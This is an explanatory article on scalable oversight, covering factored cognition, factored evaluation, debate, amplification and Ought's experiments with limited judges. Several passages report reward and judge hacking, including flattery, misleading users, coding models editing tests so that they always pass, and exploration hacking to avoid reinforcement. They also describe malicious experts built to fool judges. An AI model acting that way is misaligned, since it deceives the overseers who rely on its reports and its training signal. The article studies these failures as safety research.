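# Factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate: can limited judges oversee reasoning beyond their own?

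## What problem are the three proposals meant to solve?

Factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate are three proposals for training AI systems on tasks that the people supervising the training could neither do themselves nor check without help. They belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems accurately on such tasks. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the limited skill and time of human judges. A judge, in this literature, is the person or weaker model whose verdict decides which answer earns a reward.

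### Where a training signal comes from

To train a model for a task, developers need a training signal, which is a way to tell good performance from bad. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) notes that machine-learning theory usually takes this signal for granted, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

A model can learn a task by imitation. People demonstrate the task, for instance by writing good answers to a set of questions, and the model learns to produce what they would have produced. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, note that a model trained this way cannot do better than its examples, except that training smooths out the teachers' random errors. The model still learns any mistake that all the teachers share.

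Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less of people, who judge answers that the model produces. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the first model to score well with it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the judgements instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think that RLAIF could become the dominant way of refining language models on tasks without known answers, with each generation of models judging the next.

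Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no judge because a program supplies the reward. The program runs tests on code, checks a proof, or compares a final number with the known answer. Training then increases the average pass rate, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that RLVR is attractive because nobody has to show the model how to reach an answer if a program can check it.

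A model trained to imitate people seems limited to what people can do, while one trained on a judge's verdicts seems limited to what the judge can recognise. The second limit is looser, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, Irving and colleagues point out that a person who could not steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it landed one. They compare this gap to the one in complexity theory between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A model trained on verdicts can score higher than its judge. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a small judge model solved about 67 per cent of a set of competition-style mathematics problems on its own, while a model with more latent ability, trained only on that judge's verdicts, peaked at about 73 per cent.

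But some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate or judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" and mention economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. One could wait to see how a policy turns out, but learning from results that take years to arrive is very slow.

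### A report that nobody can check

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether a wage subsidy raised employment. The system returns a 300-page report with several hundred citations, a dozen datasets and the code behind every table. No single reader can check it in full.

Imitation would produce a system that writes such reports about as well as the economists who supplied the examples. Verdicts would produce a system whose reports please the reader, who can catch a muddled paragraph or an implausible number but cannot redo every analysis. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a very similar case, in which an AI agent carries out a project in quantitative social science. The agent should not compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the analysis around the most surprising one, but nobody would think to write that requirement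 into the instructions. A subsidy report that breaks this rule reads just as well as one that follows it, and may read better because its finding is more striking.

Automatic checks help with parts of the report. A program can confirm that the code runs, that the cited papers exist and that the tables match the output, but the subgroup trick would pass all of these checks. They are one-sided, because a failure is evidence that something is wrong, while a pass shows only that none of the faults on the list turned up. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws this distinction for all rewards based on checks of this kind.

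### Why an unreliable judge is worse than it sounds

Training could average over random mistakes by the judge, but it selects for whatever earns reward, and systematic mistakes make reward easier to earn. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is given instead of doing the task well. It is called judge hacking when the errors are the judge's.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which many companies already measure. It is a fair proxy for long-term benefit as long as nobody optimises it very hard, but an agent that maximises it may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Kenton and colleagues, the usual symptoms in language models are flattery, bragging and misleading the user.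 In their mathematics experiment, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. Automatic checkers are open to the same abuse. Li and colleagues mention coding systems that edited the tests so that they always passed, and in some such cases the model went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items that resemble real oversight work, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Committees of three raters, working without AI help, got 62.5 per cent right, while an AI model on its own got 65.3 per cent. The team kept only tasks on which models do poorly, so these figures don't measure the general accuracy of human raters. They do suggest that human verdicts on difficult items are already an unreliable basis for training.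 Human verdicts still have some value, since the committees were right on 12.7 per cent of all items where the model was wrong. Scalable oversight tries to get more out of judgement of this quality.

### The part of the problem that remains in 2026

Much of this worry has receded where a reliable checker exists. Li and colleagues observe that AI systems now match and sometimes surpass human experts in a range of demanding tasks, and they name rewards that a program can verify, in mathematics and in code, as one of the core drivers of that progress. Checkers can also verify proofs too long for any human to read through. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to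 roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose checker tests each logical step. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean had run the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

People still have some work to do here, because the checker confirms only the formal text. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code behind OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

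The subsidy report can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, because its conclusion depends on dozens of choices and no program can tell which are defensible and which are merely convenient. Li and colleagues argue that automatic rewards become harder to supply as tasks grow broader, and that many tasks are described so vaguely that a human has to do some of the verifying. Kenton and colleagues similarly see a need for methods like debate in open-ended research, summaries of very long documents, and trade-offs between values. The three proposals, if they work, would help most with tasks like these.

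### What the human does in each proposal

Factored cognition means splitting a large piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who does not see the whole. In one form, called factored generation, the tasks together produce the answer. For the subsidy report, one person would read a single study and write down what it found for workers under 25, another would decide whether two surveys define unemployment in the same way, and a third would combine five such answers into one. People would demonstrate how to split a question, answer the smallest pieces and combine the results, and models would learn to imitate them and take over most of the work.

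Factored evaluation applies the same division of labour to judging. Suppose an AI system has already written two versions of the report, and the human has to decide which is better. She cannot answer that directly, so she asks a narrower question, such as whether the main estimate in chapter four is sound, and other judges break that question down further. Eventually a judge gets a question she can answer by checking, such as "Does this table match the output of this script?" Each answer helps answer the broader question it came from, until the human can decide which version earns the reward.

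In debate, two AI systems argue over a claim, and training rewards the one that a human judge names the winner. One system defends the report. The other objects that the headline result comes from a single subgroup out of 200, the defender replies, and the exchange narrows to a point the judge can settle, such as whether the analysis log contains 200 runs. Without reading the 300 pages, the judge names a winner based on the exchange.

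The proposals come from one small group of researchers. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed amplification, which lets an agent answer a question with the help of many copies of itself. Distillation then trains a single fast model to reproduce the slower group's answers. His 2018 paper with Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on toy problems. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had worked at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the non-profit Ought to study how people and machines could deliberate by splitting the work into small pieces. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 to Ought, and Christiano also gave it a grant. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking deliberation into small tasks as a central component of Christiano's approach. In a 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, Ought then presented factored evaluation as effectively the same as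 amplification with reinforcement learning in the distillation step.

Debate has the same origins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote their 2018 paper on it at OpenAI. According to the amplification paper from later that year, the two ideas differ in who answers each subquestion: in amplification it is an independent copy of the model, and in debate it is one of the debaters, who has a position to defend.

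### Three claims to keep apart

Supporters and critics of these proposals can misunderstand each other, because "it works" may refer to any of three claims. The capability claim is that the system reasons better than people do, so it would reach sounder conclusions in its report on the subsidy than a team of economists would. The oversight claim is that the judge can tell when the system is right, so her verdict on the report matches its quality. The honesty claim is that training on such verdicts produces a system that tells the truth, and that would mention the 199 discarded subgroups even if nobody was ever going to look for them.

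Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for another. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is an example of capability without oversight. As Irving and colleagues point out, it plays so much better than a novice that the novice cannot tell whether one of its moves is good by looking at it. An experiment in which judges pick the correct answer more often after reading a debate supports the claim about oversight. But if the debaters were people, or models not trained to debate, the experiment doesn't show what that training would do to a model.

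Even if a judge's verdicts are good, a developer needs a further argument that the trained system is honest. Buhl and colleagues try to write one for a system that does AI research inside a company. The developer would have to argue that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the honesty lasts once the system is in use, and that the setting can tolerate a few errors. One obstacle they name, exploration hacking, would remain even with a perfect judge. A model could avoid trying certain arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. They do not think anyone can make a strong version of the full argument with current techniques.

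## How could many small pieces of thinking add up to more than one person can do?

Ought introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. She can answer many questions by looking up facts, doing sums and weighing a few considerations. But if someone asks her what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, and she has never heard of that branch of physics, she will run out of time before she understands the question.

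Suppose she now has 100 assistants. Each is a copy of her, just as able and motivated, with its own 15 minutes to think. The copies run so fast that she gets an answer as soon as she assigns a task. One copy can find out what supersymmetry is, another can work through the simplest example, and a third can check whether the first two used a term in the same sense. Ought calls this a one-step amplification, and then asks what happens if every assistant also gets 100 assistants.

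With one level of delegation, there are 101 workers, who think for about 25 hours in total. Two levels give 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers and about 2,525 hours. Three levels give just over a million workers and about 252,500 hours, or roughly 126 years of full-time work. The person at the top still gets her answer within 15 minutes.

Those hours probably accomplish less than the same number of hours spent by one person. A physicist who spends 2,525 hours on a problem remembers what she worked out earlier, while each copy starts with only the question it receives. Whether hard problems can be solved in pieces like this has to be tested, and as of its July 2018 progress report, Ought had run only informal trials with one user at a time.

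### One question on its way down and back up

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a simple worked example. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks one assistant for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700. She asks another for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. She then asks a third to add these two numbers and one more 5,019, and returns the result, 1,761,669, as her answer. Each assistant saw only one small calculation and could have split it further.

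This is a small example of factored generation. The task becomes harder when the material is too long for anyone to read in 15 minutes. Ought's solution is the pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A worker can open a pointer to see the data or pass it on unopened. Opening a pointer to a book, for example, shows the first few sentences and another pointer to the rest.

In the wage subsidy example, suppose the question of whether the subsidy raised employment comes with a pointer, #1, to a folder of 40 studies. The worker at the top never opens the folder. She asks which studies in #1 compare firms that got the subsidy with firms that did not, and receives a second pointer, #2, to a list of twelve. She then asks what each study in #2 found and how reliable it is. Twelve workers take one study each and, since a study may run to 60 pages, hand its sections to others. One of the twelve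 reports that employment rose by 2 per cent, but adds that firms chose whether to apply, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another worker condenses the twelve replies into three sentences, which the worker at the top uses to write her answer.

In Ought's scheme, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it each subquestion may use, which stops the delegation from going on forever. A worker who can't see how to split her question can delegate that too, by asking for a good approach to it. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls this meta-reasoning, since splitting a task is itself a task that people can split.

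Ought points out that delegation plus pointers is computationally universal, meaning that a large enough group of such workers could carry out any computation a computer can. So if they fail to solve a problem, it is because none of them, with 15 minutes each, came up with the right procedure, not because they couldn't have followed it.

Christiano calls the version with no limit on delegation HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a hypothetical machine that answers every question exactly as a certain person would if she could consult that same machine. Each time she consults it, the machine again answers as she would with its help, and so on without end. Nobody could build HCH, but the definition is useful because it separates the question of whether HCH would give good answers from the question of whether any real system would come close to giving the same ones.

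### Training a model to replace the crowd

Each further level of delegation multiplies the work in the tree by about 100. Iterated amplification and distillation avoids this by training a model to replace the tree as it grows.

If a model imitates one person working alone for 15 minutes, a person who can call it 100 times does the work of 101 people. Distillation then trains a second model to give in one step the answers that she and the first model reached together. With 100 calls to the second model, she does the work of 10,101 people, and with 100 calls to a third, about a million. These figures assume that each model imitates perfectly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest form of the method keeps training M to imitate Amp(M).

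Christiano and colleagues also wanted to use as little of the person's time as possible, so they trained a second model to predict what she would do. Their algorithm has four parts, which run side by side:

1. The person takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, and writes an answer once she has seen the replies. The system records each of her decisions.
2. The predictor learns from these records which subquestions she asks and how she combines the replies.
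3. The predictor takes her place and, with the current model answering its subquestions, works through many more questions.
4. The current model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, until it can give such answers directly.

At first the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only what she could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those simple answers. Its replies then help her answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too. The amplified system, meaning the person working with the model, stays a little ahead of the model alone, and the model keeps learning from it.

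The person has to stay involved because nothing else in the system defines a good answer. In the wage subsidy case, someone has to decide how to weigh a small gain in jobs against its cost to taxpayers. The model learns these value judgements from how the person combines the replies, at the same time as it learns to do the task well.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano draws a comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that estimates which moves are promising from a given board position. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations of the game, and the search picks better moves than the network does alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice without searching. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle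 repeats. Christiano treats the search as amplification and the training as distillation. Outside Go, something else has to replace the search, such as breaking a question into pieces and answering each.

AlphaGo Zero and amplification get their standard of success from different places. The rules of Go determine who has won. OpenAI describes AlphaGo Zero's method as strengthening a training signal that already exists, while amplification has to build one from nothing. Readers of Christiano's post argued that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both sides play badly, so the program always gets some feedback from reality, while a model that learns from copies of itself may not. One person who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for running experiments.

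### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues trained small models on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. In each puzzle, the model was given a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. A hand-written script stood in for the person. It could split each kind of question and look up single facts with guaranteed accuracy, but it was never given all the facts at once.

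| Question put to the model | How the script split it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after as many as 63 identical shuffles? | Find where it is after half of them, then do the same again from there | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions that refer to one another? | Look up its definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
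| What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Which label belongs to the cluster of linked points that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| How many steps does the shortest route between two points take? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

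For comparison, another model was trained in the ordinary way on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with, at worst, a modest slowdown, which was the researchers' main goal. It needed slightly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because it had to produce its own training data. But it called the script only thousands of times, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, more than any human expert could supply. The researchers expect that learning how to split a question will often be much easier than learning to solve it.

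This is evidence for a narrow version of the capability claim. A model can progress from trivial questions to hard ones without ever seeing a correct answer to a hard one, and a changing target doesn't by itself make training fail. But the experiments used puzzles with a known way of splitting them, and the authors acknowledge that the results don't show whether humans can split interesting real-world tasks. The models also had nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, so the experiments have little bearing on honesty.

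### Why the whole might be trustworthy

Supporters of the idea hope the group will be trustworthy as well as capable. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working on a problem. He expects each copy to make an honest effort to help the group reach its goal and to notice and correct mistakes. If every step is one that a careful, well-meaning person would take, the group could be far more capable than he is and still as trustworthy.

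He contrasts this with the search inside AlphaGo Zero. If a system used that kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world, he would not expect its aims to stay in line with what people want. Letting a system think for longer seems safer to him, because if it starts out close enough to wanting the right things, more thinking may make it both smarter and better aligned. Ought similarly distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the results. If people supervised the process behind the wage subsidy report, nobody would have to judge all 300 pages, because people would already have approved the method that produced them.

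Distillation complicates this hope because the finished model learns to reproduce the answers without keeping any of the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that the model may reach those answers in a completely different way from the person who split the question. They count this as an advantage, since solving pieces separately is often much less efficient than looking at a problem as a whole. But it also means that the careful steps only produce the training data and don't run when someone uses the model. One reader of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post thought making distillation safe was the hardest challenge in the whole approach.

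Even if distillation worked perfectly, the scheme would succeed only if the task could be split into pieces that people can handle separately and errors stayed small as answers moved up the tree.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the first assumption is weaker than it seems. In their example, a person has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate construction costs, forecast ridership on each line, and look for groups of passengers whom a design serves badly, and the person would then weigh the findings. The division of labour doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and office politics don't get in their way. This argument is reasonable for a single round of training, but every later round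 needs a further gain, and a person who has run out of useful ways to split a question can't provide one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky could see no single way of filling in the details that would make the whole scheme work, and he considered the problems severe. In a summary of his objections, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies, he complained that Christiano's answers tended to resolve one difficulty while making others worse.

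### What happens to small errors

The second assumption is easier to put into numbers. Suppose each of the 10,101 workers in the tree with two levels of delegation has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the final answer. The chance that every worker gets it right is 0.999 to the power of 10,101, or about 0.004 per cent, so the group would almost certainly fail even though each worker is very reliable.

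Real trees should tolerate errors better than this. A wrong figure from one minor study need not change the verdict on the subsidy, and a worker who gets an absurd reply can ask again. But reliability still tends to fall as calls are added, because each one is another chance of error, and Ought concluded that a workable scheme has to increase reliability along with capability. Even in the 2018 puzzles, the amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions one level shallower, because the system needed several correct replies from the model to get one answer right.

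One way to reduce these errors is to give each step to three workers and take the majority answer. If each worker is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.001, that is about three in a million. The chance that all 10,101 steps are right then rises from 0.004 per cent to about 97 per cent, for three times the work.

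Language models have since shown that this can work at a much larger scale. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A system that gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong should fail after about 100 steps. The paper's system completed more than a million without an error by cutting the task into the smallest possible steps, voting on each one and flagging suspicious outputs. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a well-known algorithm determines every move. Voting is harder to use when a worker has to decide how to split an open question, because sensible people may each propose a different split, leaving no majority.

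Voting also relies on workers making mistakes independently. Suppose one mistake in ten comes from the question itself, perhaps from a phrase that misleads all three workers. The chance of a shared mistake is only 0.01 per cent per step, but it lowers the tree's chance of success from 97 per cent to about 36 per cent. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the same phrase would mislead them too. If half of all mistakes are shared, the tree succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

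The workers in the thought experiment are copies of one person, and those in the trained version are copies of one model, so they may share mistakes. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (moving together perfectly), the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average correlation between pairs was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. It is unclear from the study whether the cause is similar training text or something about the questions, although errors in the answer key explain little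 of it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Some of that gap comes from pooling a strong model with weaker ones. But 15 independent voters who were each right 80 per cent of the time would reach a correct majority on more than 99 per cent of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, including most of those the majority got wrong.

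Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. But all four studies gave the models whole questions, and the mistakes that remain on very small steps may be mostly random slips, as the Towers of Hanoi result suggests. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when a step calls for judgement, such as deciding whether two groups of firms are comparable.

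Christiano distinguishes random failures from failures that a particular situation triggers. As an example of the first kind, he writes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. But a large group of copies of him is very unlikely to contain more than one with that urge on the same day, so the others can outvote it.

A check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion can catch a shared mistake. In the shortest-route puzzle, the script tested whether the proposed first point was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark instead of a number if it wasn't. A report on a wage subsidy has few steps that a script could test this way, so people or models would have to do most of the checking.

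## Can a judge check an answer by checking its parts?

Factored evaluation lets someone else write the answer and splits up only the work of judging it. Ought imagines a person who needs help from experts, human or artificial, who know more than she does and care only about the score she gives them. She can't redo their work and often can't follow their full reasoning, but she can ask narrower questions before choosing between two answers.

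### From a hard choice to an easy one

In his 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge has to decide whether the project could have worked. She has not read the Wikipedia article about it, but two experts have. One expert says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The other says it could not have, because the approach had fundamental problems. Both answers are plausible to someone who has never heard of the project.

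The judge asks for the best argument that the project could have worked. The reply is that *MythBusters*, a science television show, proved that a boat can be built from this material. She doesn't know how strong this argument is, so she asks.

A second judge takes over this question and sees only the question and two new answers to it. One answer is that the argument is strong. The other is that a claim refutes the argument, namely that the show's own presenters did not think the method would work at scale. She splits the problem into two questions: whether the claim would refute the argument if it were true, and whether it is true.

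A third judge has to decide whether the claim is true, and each expert gives her a quotation from the article. In one, the presenters conclude that the material is bulletproof. In the other, they have built a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The judge can see that only the second quotation answers the question, without knowing anything else about the project.

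The verdicts then go back up to the earlier judges. The claim is true and would refute the argument, so the second judge rejects the answer that called the argument strong. The first judge learns that the best case for the carrier is weak. She might still want to test the opposing case in the same way, but she now has a reason to choose "could not have worked", even though none of the judges has read the article.

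Ought planned to eventually use the judge's choices as rewards for training a language model. Both answers would be samples from that model, and training would reinforce the one the judge picked.

### The argument that it scales

The argument for using this method on much harder questions works like mathematical induction, which proves a statement for the simplest case and then shows that each case follows from the one before. Ought's example is a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses.

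Say that a question is at level 0 if a judge can compare two answers to it directly. A question is at level 1 if she can compare the answers once she has good answers to some level 0 questions, and so on.

At level 0, the judge might ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. One expert lists appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and another lists fraud and cancer risk. The judge reads the ten posts and rewards the expert whose list matches them. An expert who wants the reward does best by reporting the posts accurately.

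Suppose rewards favour good answers to every question up to level *k*. Experts who maximise their reward will then answer those questions well. A judge comparing two answers to a question at level *k* + 1 can ask the experts questions from levels up to *k*, and by definition their replies are enough for her to pick the better of the two. So rewards favour good answers at level *k* + 1 as well. In the example, she moves from what the posts discuss to which factors matter, then to how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, and finally to the decision.

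The conclusion follows if three assumptions hold. Judges must find a chain of subquestions that leads from the hard question down to level 0. Experts must be capable enough to find the good answer when they are rewarded for it. And judges must not make mistakes, because a wrong verdict at one level becomes a false premise at the next.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a similar method, recursive reward modelling. The user first trains an agent on tasks she can judge alone, then uses it to help her judge the next agent. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, she would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. She still gives the overall verdict herself, whereas a judge in factored evaluation sees only her own small question. Together, the assistants have to cover every aspect of the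 task, since the new agent might change any unassessed aspect in arbitrary and harmful ways. A further agent could look for aspects they miss. The paper explicitly compares this process to induction, on the condition that errors do not build up from one agent to the next, which it calls an open question.

The lowest-level questions may also be harder to judge than the induction assumes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about even this narrow question. Splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the final judgment then depends on verdicts that are only somewhat reliable.

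### Why Ought stopped splitting the task itself

Until early 2019, Ought's experiments used factored generation, in which the small tasks together produce the answer. In one exercise, participants had to list all the nouns in a sentence. In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, and the same exercise became choosing whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the question about nouns. Ought gave four reasons for the switch in its October 2019 progress update.

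If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild their skill out of small steps, as long as someone can tell whether the answers are good. Evaluating an answer is also often easier than producing one, as it is with a Sudoku.

The third reason came from the experiments, where any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Ought could save work by letting an expert answer for whole branches and expanding only the most difficult ones. If an adversary picks the branches to expand, and wins by finding a place where the split fails, the method is already close to factored evaluation.

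The fourth reason is that training a model by factored generation requires an additional measure of how far its output is from the human demonstration. Suppose a group of workers summarises one study of the wage subsidy as "Employment rose by 2 per cent, but firms chose whether to apply." A model that could reproduce such summaries perfectly would need no other guidance, but a real model will write something different, and the example alone doesn't define how bad the difference is. Counting shared words would favour a version that drops the warning about the firms over a paraphrase that keeps both points in new words. Factored evaluation doesn't need such a measure, because the judges can compare any two outputs, and their choice of the better one is the reward.

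Training on a reward also risks judge hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judges' blind spots. This is less of a problem for imitation, which doesn't push the model towards those blind spots. Factored evaluation therefore has to work even when an expert is trying to fool the judges, and Ought designed its experiments to test whether it does.

### One honest expert and one malicious one

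In the 2019 trials, a typical question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick her into accepting a plausible but wrong one. She could trust only the quotations, because neither expert could lie about what a quotation said or where it appeared in the text.

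The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question went to a different judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a malicious answer under the same rules. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking any further questions.

Ought wanted to show that judges would pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. By October 2019 it had not yet shown that the method "works reliably" on these reading tasks. Many trees were too large to finish. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question.

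Researchers can't tell from an unfinished tree whether a way of asking questions leads to the right answer, so Ought introduced a variant called Most Interesting Branch. In it, the two experts agree to follow a single path down the tree and concede everything else, much as debaters do.

Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win. Instead, many participants found tactics that worked only under these rules and for album reviews. Some ideas were more general. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the answers, and then carry it out. Another idea was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be the better one, and which aspects of it might mislead. A third was to have the experts lay out the complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, so that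 judges could check it. Ought thought these ideas were all promising but that none was sufficient, and decided that its own staff should develop strategies and test them on trees with a single layer.

The malicious expert could win by luck if a participant misread a question. Ought planned to reduce such errors by giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

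The next experiment used complete arguments written in advance. Saunders, Rachbach, Evans and colleagues at Ought published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false.

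The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether it was true or false. A claim tree lays out the main claim, the subclaims that support it, and the evidence for each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

Every claim had three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw it with quotations for and against. At depth 2, the claim depended on subclaims, each with its own quotations. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

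Participants judged one step at a time and saw neither the review nor the rest of the tree. Some read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. The team accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. This strict rule suited Ought's priority, since it was more worried about accepting false claims than about rejecting true ones.

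At least four people judged each step, and the team combined their estimates into one verdict using a percentile and a threshold. If four judges gave a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, and the step passes if that figure is above the threshold. Choosing a low percentile gives more weight to the sceptical judges.

The researchers built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgements for every step. Of these, 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements across all three depths. Those who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

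| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the estimates | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classifies correctly. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees. The perfect precision at depth 0 means little because it comes from only two accepted claims. A rule that rejected every claim would have an accuracy of 0.51.

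The depth-2 result looks encouraging. Ten of the eleven claims the method accepted were true, even though no participant had seen more than a fragment of the argument. But it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

### How fragile the result was

The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth separately, they looked for the combination that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. At depth 2, a slightly higher threshold made little difference, but two other combinations gave much weaker results:

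| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is very close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. So in the best settings, one person's very low estimate could cause a step, and with it the whole claim, to be rejected. This worked because participants tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert thought the claim was false, and people who judged the same step often disagreed widely. Using the average would have meant accepting more false claims.

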